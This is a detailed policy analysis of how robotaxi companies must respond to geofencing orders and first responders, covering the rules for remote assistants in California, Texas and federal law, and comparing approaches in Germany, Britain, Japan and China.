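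The time limit starts when the company receives the message. That moment is clear for an answered phone call, but less clear for an email that sits unopened for ten minutes. The hotline, which companies must now answer within 30 seconds, may be the safest channel because the dispatcher knows that a person has heard the order. But a dispatcher who phones three companies in turn will reach the last one a few minutes late, so one electronic message to all of them would be quicker.

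The law doesn't require the company to confirm that it received the commander's message or to report how many of its cars are still inside the area, so the commander may not find out whether the message worked. A May 2024 draft, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), would have required each car to signal, at a distance of at least 100 feet, when it was complying with an official's direction. The law that passed doesn't require this, so an officer who sees a robotaxi moving in the area can't tell whether it is leaving.

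### When a car can't easily leave

The law has no exception for a car carrying a passenger. If the passenger is going to a restaurant in the closed block, the car can let them out at the edge of the area. Deciding whether to close an area is harder when somebody has called a robotaxi to escape a wildfire, because a message that keeps empty cars out also keeps out the one coming for them. Officials could leave a pick-up street outside the area if they plan for it in time.

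Traffic can trap a car that is trying to obey the instruction. Live in the Future complains that the law doesn't distinguish between an area that a car can leave in 30 seconds and one that it can't leave at all. That complaint is fair, although the website wrongly claims that everything from the official's decision to the car's exit must happen within 120 seconds. A trapped car should pull towards the kerb and leave as much room as it can. A car already parked out of the way may do more harm by leaving, since it would have to pull into the lane that fire engines need.

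A message also doesn't have to include an exit route. In the burning street, the officer wants the car to take the alley, but the ADS might plan a route past the fire engine. Officials could avoid this by adding an exit route or by telling parked cars to stay where they are, but companies would then have to build software that can use those details.

An instruction can't reach a car that has lost its connection. The California DMV requires companies to use a redundant communications network, monitor the link continuously, and describe what the car will do if the link fails. A company could still meet the two-minute limit by sending an instruction that some of its cars never receive. The danger is greatest in a power cut or a wildfire, which can disrupt the mobile network and give officials a reason to close an area. Cars should acknowledge each instruction, so that the company can give the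 dispatcher a list of any that didn't, with their last known locations.

The area is easy to get wrong. San Francisco has both a 7th Street and a 7th Avenue, miles apart. An error of 0.01 degrees in latitude moves the area by about 1.1 kilometres. If an official gives only an intersection, such as "Grant and Pine", the company has to guess how many blocks around it the official meant.

The law lets officials extend an area's duration but has no procedure for shrinking, moving or cancelling it. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft required officials to tell the company as soon as practicable when the situation had cleared. The enacted law relies on the stated duration instead, which spares a busy commander a task but could keep cars out of the wrong neighbourhood for hours. An official would presumably send a correction anyway, and a sensible company would follow it.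 The company could catch many errors earlier by sending back a map of the area with the number of its cars inside. It should do this while it instructs the fleet, so that the check doesn't use up any of the two minutes.

### Use since July 2026

There appears to be no published account of an official sending a geofencing message since July 1, 2026. Officials may have sent some without announcing it, but without a record, outsiders can't judge how the companies performed.

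The July 4 gridlock in San Francisco came three days after the duty took effect. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that tow trucks had to remove stranded Waymo cars, but does not mention a geofencing message. An agency that gave notice on July 1 might have waited until mid-August for the company's instructions. Fireworks with a published start time are also hard to describe as a sudden, unexpected occurrence, although a resulting traffic jam that blocks an ambulance might qualify. By that point, a car with a flat battery could not move in response to a message.

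A proposed federal law, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would let local officials send geofencing notices for major events as well as emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents*. Representative Kevin Mullin announced the bill with San Francisco officials. It would have suited July 4 better than California's definition does, because the city could have kept most of the cars away before the crowd arrived.

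Another California law, Senate Bill 1246, should provide better information starting July 1, 2028. Engadget reports that companies will then have to tell local authorities the location and status of their vehicles during a system-wide failure, and publish more about their response times. For geofencing, it would be useful to know when the company received each message, when it instructed the fleet, and when the last car left.

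### Checking who sent the order

The law has no procedure for checking that a geofencing message comes from an official. The company has two minutes to act from the time it receives the message, so any check has to fit within that time. The California DMV requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". This requirement clearly covers an intruder who breaks into the software, but it may not cover somebody who phones the hotline and pretends to be a fire captain.

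Companies could use several kinds of check, for geofencing and for orders to a single car. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Check | Added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A registered account for each agency | A few seconds, after set-up | Crews from another county may have no account |
| A code that changes regularly | About 10 seconds | Responders forget it or pass it around |
| A call back to the agency's dispatch centre | A minute or more | The centre may be too busy to answer |
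| A remote assistant who looks through the car's cameras | 10 to 30 seconds | A costume can look real, and the method needs a car nearby |

Registered accounts are the best way to verify geofencing requests, because the agency has to contact the company in advance anyway. The accounts should belong mainly to dispatch centres, because individual officers change jobs and lose phones. A firefighter could then radio a dispatcher, who already knows that the fire is real and can send the request within seconds.

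Caller ID is weak evidence because callers can fake their number. Calling back on a number the company already has is much safer, but it adds to the work of a 911 centre during an emergency. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quotes San Francisco's Mary Ellen Carroll warning that extra calls about robotaxis can delay help for people in "true life-and-death situations". Her dispatchers waited on hold for Waymo during the December power cut, and if Waymo had to call back about every order, its staff could also end up waiting for a dispatcher.

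Cameras are more useful for verifying an order given at the car. An assistant can see whether the person is in uniform and whether a fire engine or police car is nearby, and can ask which incident they are attending. An impostor can get a uniform much more easily than they can fake a fire. Tesla asks responders to show identification to a camera, and Waymo's staff check who a responder is before they authorise manual mode. Neither company has published how often impostors pass these checks or how often real officers are turned away.

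The more disruption a false order could cause, the more checking it needs. Suppose one geofencing message in 1,000 is false, and acting on it would send ten cars on a five-minute detour. That would waste 50 minutes of driving, or an average of three seconds per message, so a one-minute call-back before every instruction would not be worth the delay at a fire. If the message covers a whole city and would take 800 cars out of service for an hour, the average loss rises to 48 minutes per message, and a call-back is justified.

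This calculation assumes that the share of false messages is fixed, but that share would rise if pranksters learned that nobody checked. For a small area, a company can discourage them by instructing its fleet immediately and then checking with the agency. If the message is false, the company cancels the instruction and passes the sender's details to the police.

### Stopping a car without a badge

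In 2023, protesters in San Francisco used traffic cones to immobilise robotaxis because they objected to the companies' expansion there. The method spread through online videos. The cars were designed to stop when something seemed wrong, so the protesters did not have to impersonate an officer or break into any software.

Most people can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, so a strict identity check on orders to stop would give little protection and could put a real officer in danger. Strict checks should apply to orders that a bystander can't already enforce. Unlocking the doors could expose a passenger to an attacker, switching to manual mode could let a thief take the car, and a false order to drive on could send it into cross traffic.

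A car that stops for anybody puts its passengers at risk. A driver who doubts that a police car is genuine can drive slowly to a well-lit place before stopping, but a robotaxi passenger can't. Remote staff should speak to the passenger before unlocking anything, and keep the doors locked from the outside while they check whether the police are genuine. The California DMV requires a way for remote staff and passengers to talk when conditions endanger the passengers' safety, so the car should already have the equipment.

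### When an officer, a passenger and the company disagree

Under California DMV rules, a passenger may summon the car or enter a destination but "has no role in the operation of that vehicle" while the automated driving system drives. If the passenger wants to go home and an officer has closed the road, the car should obey the officer. The passenger should still be able to get out where it is safe, since an order to move the car is not an order to keep the passenger inside.

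The law is less clear about what companies must enable officials to do. It requires a remote human to be able to "immobilize" the car, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. A company could argue that any one of these is enough, but being able only to immobilise a car does little to help clear a blocked street. The law also requires that police and firefighters have access to an override system only in cars that have one, so it probably doesn't force Zoox to add a control to a vehicle built without one.

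The state's clearest instruction concerns heavy trucks. When a truck with no driver present needs a detour, a remote assistant or remote driver "shall follow direction given by first responders", traffic control staff or traffic control devices. But if the detour conflicts with the truck's height, length or weight limits, the California DMV requires the company to make sure the truck can park legally while somebody checks that it can take the route safely. A tall truck directed towards a low bridge, for example, should not proceed until that check is done.

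A similar conflict can arise when an officer orders a robotaxi into an alley. Companies must certify that their cars are "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside the operational design domain disclosed to the state. If the alley in the burning street lies outside that domain, the company can't have the ADS drive there. Somebody has to drive the car, remotely or by hand, or the officer has to accept another way out.

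A reasonable order of priority would be avoiding immediate physical harm, then the officer's direction, the company's normal rules and finally the passenger's destination. The company should have to explain a refusal at once, so that the officer can call a tow truck if, for example, the car can't enter an alley. An officer's direction to a car at the scene should also override a geofencing message, since the officer may need to send the car through the closed area to get it out. California's rules don't address conflicts between the two.

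### Police power over a passenger's journey

Remote control makes it easier for police to stop people. An officer usually has to find a human driver's car and follow it with lights on, but a phone call to a robotaxi company could stop a passenger anywhere in the city. The law allows geofencing only in emergencies, and it restricts override access to police and firefighters "in case of emergency". It doesn't similarly limit why an official may ask remote staff to immobilise a car, though it does call the hotline an emergency line.

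Existing constitutional limits on police stops should still apply. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, so a passenger can challenge it in court. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the court rejected police checkpoints whose main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. Neither case involved a stop made through a company, and passengers can't easily challenge such a stop if the app tells them only that the car has a technical problem.

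Officials could also use geofencing to keep robotaxis several streets away from a large, spontaneous demonstration by describing it as a threat to property. Sometimes that would be justified, because a car could get stuck in the crowd. But it would make it harder for people who rely on robotaxis, including some who can't drive, to attend or get home. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes geofencing messages as a way for local officials to impose "emergency bans" on driverless cars in certain zones. The 2024 law doesn't require anybody to review such a ban afterwards.

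Logging every order would make misuse easier to detect without slowing the emergency response. Each log should record who gave the order, why, which area or car it covered, and how long it lasted. A city could publish the geofencing logs after a short delay, and a company could tell passengers when an official had stopped or diverted their car, unless a court ordered otherwise. The logs should leave out passengers' names and destinations, because a list of everyone who tried to reach a protest would create a new privacy problem.

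## Who is responsible for remote operation, and what does the law require?

Officials send a geofencing order to a company, but a single car that needs direction often gets it from a remote assistant. Waymo and its critics disagree about whether that assistant is a driver. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo testified that its assistants "provide guidance; they do not remotely drive the vehicles", and that the car always controls the driving.

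In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that being in charge of a task isn't the same as performing all of it. He argues that an assistant who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving. Waymo also described the assistant's information as "just one additional input", but Koopman points out that the same is true of an accelerator pedal, because a modern car's computer combines the pedal's signal with many others before it powers the wheels.

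California's rules give his argument some support. The California DMV defines the driving task to include recognising and classifying objects, and a remote driver as somebody who performs "part or all" of that task in real time. The assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was classifying an object. But the rules also define a remote assistant as somebody who provides "information or advice" when a car meets a situation it can't manage, so the assistant's answer fits both definitions. The overlap comes from SAE's standard. The DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it adopted SAE's definitions after companies complained that its draft didn't match industry practice.

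Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, the Austin case would count as remote assistance, because the assistant's answer changed the software's information about the bus and the ADS then planned and drove the path.

Koopman goes further and suggests that a Waymo car may drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. This is less convincing, because at Level 2 a human watches the road the whole time and can brake at once. A Waymo assistant joins late and looks at a video for a few seconds while the automated driving system goes on avoiding collisions, so nobody is supervising the car as Level 2 requires.

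His argument about a Waymo help page is stronger. According to the page, the car is responsible for its own driving in autonomous mode. But a car can't pay a fine or appear in court, so a person or a company has to be legally responsible for its driving.

### What depends on the word "driver"

Traffic law gives most of its duties to drivers. A remote assistant who counts as a driver needs a licence valid where the car is and has to pass the state's test. If the assistant is only an adviser, the company can choose the qualifications and training unless a separate rule covers them.

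Whether a remote assistant legally counts as a driver also affects who can be held responsible for a mistake. If the assistant does, police could ticket them, and an injured person could sue them as well as the company. Both would be difficult if the assistant were abroad. A Texas court, for example, would struggle to make somebody in the Philippines testify.

In the United States, which government makes the rules for remote assistants may depend on whether they are described as drivers or as part of the automated system. States license drivers, while NHTSA regulates how vehicles are designed and perform. A state therefore has a stronger case for setting standards for assistants if they resemble drivers, and a company that wants a single national rule has a reason to describe them as part of the system.

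The company should be liable for a remote assistant's wrong answer, whether or not the law calls the assistant a driver. Ticketing the assistant in Austin would not have fixed the ambiguous question on the screen or the software that accepted the answer. The company controls both, along with the training and the number of people on duty. Lawmakers can still set qualifications for assistants without calling them drivers.

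### Assistants in the Philippines

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but do not need an American one. Markey's office calls this "an unprecedented safety risk" because the rules of the road differ between countries. It also warns that foreign law, rather than American law, may govern cybersecurity and data protection at an overseas site.

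In its defence, Waymo says these staff advise and don't drive. It also says that it certifies each of them for particular types of request, and that its US-based Event Response Team handles crashes and police stops.

The objection about road rules is the strongest of these criticisms. Many countries have no law requiring oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus, so a person who learned to drive there might not know why a folded or extended stop arm matters. But an American licence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin was in Michigan.

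A driving licence is also a poor match for the job, because it partly tests whether somebody can handle a car, which an assistant never has to do. Motional told Markey's staff that all its agents have US licences except a few who can't get one because of a physical disability, and those few may still know the rules well. A written exam on the traffic law of each state where the cars operate, with video questions about buses, police and closed lanes, would test the right knowledge and work equally well in Michigan and the Philippines.

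Waymo hasn't published error rates for its two groups of assistants. If the overseas group made more mistakes on the same kinds of prompt, that would be a good reason to move the work or change the training. Without those figures, neither Waymo nor its critics have shown that location affects safety.

### California's standards for remote staff

California sets separate requirements for the two jobs. The state DMV's testing rules contain these requirements, and its deployment rules apply them to commercial service.

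| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid, and held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no injury crash that was their fault, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Training | Company certifies them for each task | Company certifies them for each type of request |
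| Fatigue | Company must assess and reduce the risk | No requirement |

The rules don't specify which country must issue the assistant's licence. They require the company to record which jurisdiction issued it, which suggests that regulators expected some licences to come from elsewhere. Waymo can probably keep using assistants with Philippine licences.

It is strange to leave out fatigue for remote assistants, because a tired assistant who wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus can do as much harm as a tired remote driver.

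Some jobs don't fit clearly into either column. Waymo's Event Response Team, for example, can make a stopped car creep out of a freeway lane. An operator who starts and stops that movement seems to be performing part of the driving task in real time. If the DMV agrees, anyone who does this in California needs a remote driver permit.

Companies also have to explain how they decide the number of assistants to have available, but the state sets no minimum. An applicant for a driverless permit must report the average and maximum delay on its connection, so if Aurora and Tesla apply, the DMV should receive figures that they withheld from Markey.

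During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, a remote assistant must obey the police officer and must not make the car move unless an officer directs it. At other times, such as when a firefighter wants a car out of the way, the assistant need only "have the ability" to follow responders' instructions, which is weaker than a duty to follow them. Other laws against disobeying officials may fill this gap, but the DMV could have closed it by requiring assistants to follow any reasonable order from a responder at an emergency.

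### A ticket with no driver's name on it

California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since July 1, 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law sends the notice to the manufacturer, which in these rules means the company behind the automated driving system. According to Inside Global Tech, the company must respond within 72 hours.

Because of this, the dispute over whether a remote assistant counts as a driver matters less for ordinary violations. If an assistant's wrong answer leads a car past a school bus in California, the notice goes to the company either way.

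A notice is mainly useful as a record. The DMV can ask the company for more information, and if it finds a danger to the public, it can limit the fleet's size or speed, or restrict where and in what weather it drives. These restrictions can cost a company far more than a traffic ticket. But an officer has to see the violation and find time for the paperwork, which is unlikely during an emergency such as a building fire.

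The notices may also not cover remote driving. They apply to violations in "autonomous mode", when the ADS is performing the driving task, and a car under a remote driver's control isn't in that mode. It isn't in "conventional mode" either, because that requires a driver in the driver's seat. But the remote driver fits the DMV's definition of a driver, a person who drives when the car isn't in autonomous mode, so police could presumably write an ordinary ticket. A company whose staff switch between giving advice and driving remotely would need accurate logs to show which they were doing at the time of a violation.

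### Texas regulates the company

Texas had few special rules for driverless cars until recently. Senate Bill 2807 passed in 2025 and took effect that September, but companies didn't yet need permission to operate. The final rules took effect on February 27, 2026, and since May 28 every company that runs automated vehicles commercially in Texas has needed a state authorisation, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects the change with robotaxis that had blocked emergency responders.

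To get the authorisation, a company needs insurance, registration, a device that records data for use after a crash, and vehicles that can obey traffic law. It also has to file its plan for first responders with the Texas Department of Public Safety. The plan may be fairly general, since a letter from the Office of the Texas Governor describes it as one that "generally details" how responders may interact with the vehicle. None of the six requirements in TxDMV's information sheet for police covers the licences, training or answer times of remote staff.

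TxDMV defines the operator as the person or entity that "causes the Automated Driving System to engage". The operator is also generally responsible for meeting the authorisation requirements, so it should normally be the company, although the definition read literally might include a passenger who presses a start button.

The department can act against a company only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, meaning a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of bodily function. A robotaxi that traps an ambulance carrying a dying patient might meet that test, but one that traps an empty fire engine returning to its station almost certainly wouldn't. The Waymo car that blocked an ambulance after the Austin shooting is harder to classify, because the ambulance had another way through.

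Local police and the Department of Public Safety still enforce traffic law, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The public can now file complaints online and check whether a company is authorised. This helps an officer identify who is responsible for a car, but it doesn't ensure somebody competent will answer when the officer calls.

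### What the federal government has left open

No federal standard covers remote assistance. On March 31, 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use it. In his letter, which was more moderate than his office's report, he wrote that remote assistants aren't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but that poor oversight can create new risks. NHTSA plans to issue voluntary guidance on remote assistance, which falls well short of what he requested.

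Several bills in Congress touch on the subject:

- The SELF DRIVE Act would create federal rules for automated vehicles and limit what states and cities can regulate. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it.
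- The BUILD America 250 Act includes a framework for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it concerns how they operate and leaves vehicle design to NHTSA. Pou (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Ms. Pou of New Jersey*, proposed a study of the qualifications that remote drivers may need and of programmes to train remote assistants.
- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July, would require a hotline with a 30-second answer time. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how driverless cars support responders. Fischer writes that companies could face civil penalties if they don't comply.

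None of these had become law by the end of July 2026. Mullin's bill most directly addresses the situation of the officer in the burning street, because it would create a federal duty towards responders and a penalty for ignoring it.

An earlier truck bill (Office of Representative Fong, 2025) defines remote assistance more broadly than SAE does. SAE limits it to help for an ADS that meets a situation "it cannot manage", while the bill covers situations where remote assistance "could provide clarity". The bill's definition fits Waymo's practice better, since Waymo's cars send prompts even when they could continue alone. But it also makes assistance sound optional, which could weaken the case for regulating it. The bill would also forbid regulations that "unduly" burden companies running automated trucks.

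### Can federal law override California's rules?

Lawyers at Covington argue in Inside Global Tech that federal law may override some of California's requirements, such as the two-way voice device for responders and the light inside the cabin that shows when the ADS is on. Both affect how a company builds the car, and NHTSA regulates vehicle design.

Where a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law bars states from setting a different standard for that aspect. NHTSA has no standard for voice links to a remote operator, so this limit doesn't apply to them. A company could argue instead that a state rule on them interferes with a federal policy. Honda won with that argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), when the US Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints.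 NHTSA hasn't made a comparable decision about voice links.

California's position could weaken if that changes. NHTSA is working with an affiliate of SAE on a national performance standard, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. The SELF DRIVE Act could go further. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* quotes Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, who writes that the act would "slice that patchwork to tatters". California attaches many of its rules on remote staff to its permits, so a federal law that abolished the permits could remove those rules too.

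A single national standard would spare responders from learning different procedures in each state. But the loss would outweigh that benefit if Congress removed California's answer-time and training rules before NHTSA had written any of its own.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law gives the remote human a separate role, called the technical supervisor, which avoids much of the argument about drivers. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle during operation, and may approve a manoeuvre the car proposes only if it won't endanger traffic. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, but must deactivate it at once when it signals that it should be off. If the car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps safety requires.

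The keeper, usually the company that runs the car, must make sure somebody carries out these duties. It is also liable to crash victims without proof of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in a single accident. A careless supervisor can be personally liable too, but the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor. An injured person therefore doesn't need to work out whether the software or the supervisor was at fault.

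Under German traffic rules, a police officer's directions take priority over signs and other traffic rules, although road users must still take care. In the case of the burning street, a car that reverses up a one-way street because an officer ordered it to isn't breaking the rules. In practice, this exception helps only if the software or the supervisor recognises the order.

These parts of the law have been in force since 2021, and the ordinance with the technical details since 2022. Shi and colleagues also list a separate ordinance on remote driving. It took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial period and treats the person who steers remotely as the driver.

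### Britain, Japan and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would make a licensed company responsible for journeys with nobody in the car who could take over. This company, called a "no-user-in-charge operator", must detect problems and respond to them. It has to satisfy the government that it is competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Act doesn't specify how quickly the operator's staff must answer or what they may tell the car to do, since ministers are supposed to settle those details in regulations.

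The Act includes a useful test for the dispute between Waymo and Koopman. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car would generally meet this test while a remote assistant answers a prompt about a lane, because the assistant isn't watching in order to intervene. It might not meet the test if someone were following the live video with a finger on a stop button.

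In Britain, the insurer generally pays the victims of a crash that an automated car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act adds compliance notices and fines for companies, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. Most of the new system isn't operating yet. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring in the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company will have an operator's licence before the second half of 2027.

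Japan has had a permit system for Level 4 services since April 2023. A company must get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and appoint a supervisor who is in the car or watches remotely. If automated driving ends on the road, the supervisor must check whether police instructions or an approaching emergency vehicle require action and, if so, arrange it. After a crash, the duties include calling the fire service if somebody is hurt, informing the police and sending staff to the scene.

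Japan's approach comes closer than the others to meeting the needs of the officer in the burning street, because it links the remote supervisor to the police and to people who can physically reach the car. The supervisor doesn't need a driving licence. The commission can suspend or cancel the company's permit, and Japan's compulsory insurance law makes the party that runs a vehicle liable for injuries unless it can prove several defences. But Japan's early services were small and slow, so they provide little evidence of how one supervisor would cope with a fleet the size of Waymo's.

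China's national traffic law is still written for human drivers, and city regulations cover much of what it leaves out. In Shenzhen, under rules in force since August 2022, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car is responsible for its traffic violations and must compensate victims when the car is at fault. The owner or manager can then seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Beijing and Wuhan have had their own regulations since spring 2025.

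Since December 2023, guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport have allowed fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers if the city agrees, with at least one officer for every three cars. The guidelines are a trial document rather than a statute. The central government paused new licences after the Wuhan outage in 2026.

| Place | Who must be available | What that person can do | Who answers for a mistake |
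|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote support staff, within 30 seconds | Stop the car, let a responder move it, or have it move as directed | The company receives the notice |
| Texas | The contact in the company's responder plan | Whatever the plan provides | Generally the company, as operator |
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the car | The keeper, and a careless supervisor |
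| Britain (not yet fully in force) | Licensed operator | Left to regulations | The insurer first, with penalties for the company |
| Japan | Supervisor, in the car or remote | End automated driving and arrange help | The permit holder |
| Shenzhen | Remote safety officer, under national guidelines | Intervene remotely | The owner or manager |

All six systems place most of the responsibility on a company, an owner or an insurer, so a victim rarely has to find the individual who made the mistake. They differ far more on who must answer calls and how soon.

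### Fixed rules or results?

A government can tell a company exactly what to do, such as answer within 30 seconds or hire licensed staff. It can also require a result, such as not obstructing responders, and let the company decide how to achieve it.

Fixed rules are easy to check, and they apply before anyone gets hurt. An officer can use a watch to check whether a call took too long. But a company can obey fixed rules without solving the problem. In Austin, Waymo apparently answered the officer's call within half a minute, and the ambulance still had to take another route.

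China's staffing rule of one remote officer for every three cars would require 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000, while Waymo had about 70 in February 2026. That many people would have helped greatly during the San Francisco power cut, but on an ordinary day most of them would have nothing to do. The rule would also give a company little reason to improve its software, because cars that rarely need help would require just as many staff. And the extra staff couldn't help if the connection failed, as it may have in Wuhan.

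A rule based on results would reward better software, better staffing and faster roadside crews equally. The obvious measure is how long a car keeps blocking a responder after someone asks the company to move it. Regulators would have to subtract delays the company didn't cause, such as a crowd around the car.

Penalties for bad results work only if breaking the rule costs more than preventing the problem:

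fine × share of blockages detected > cost of preventing one blockage

Suppose extra roadside staff cost $20,000 for each blockage they prevent, and the city records one blockage in four. The fine would then have to be more than $80,000 for hiring them to save the company money. These figures are illustrative, but San Francisco does miss cases, because its crews don't stop to record every car they move during an emergency. Companies already have to give the California DMV data on immobilised vehicles. If that data raised the detected share to four in five, a fine of just over $25,000 would be enough.

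A company's past results are a poor guide to how well it would cope with a rare disaster. It could go years without a citywide power cut, pay no fines, and still have far too few people to handle one. Regulators should set fixed requirements for that risk, including a staffed emergency line and regular exercises in which many cars request help at once. For everyday blockages, they should measure how quickly the lane clears and fine the company when it takes too long.
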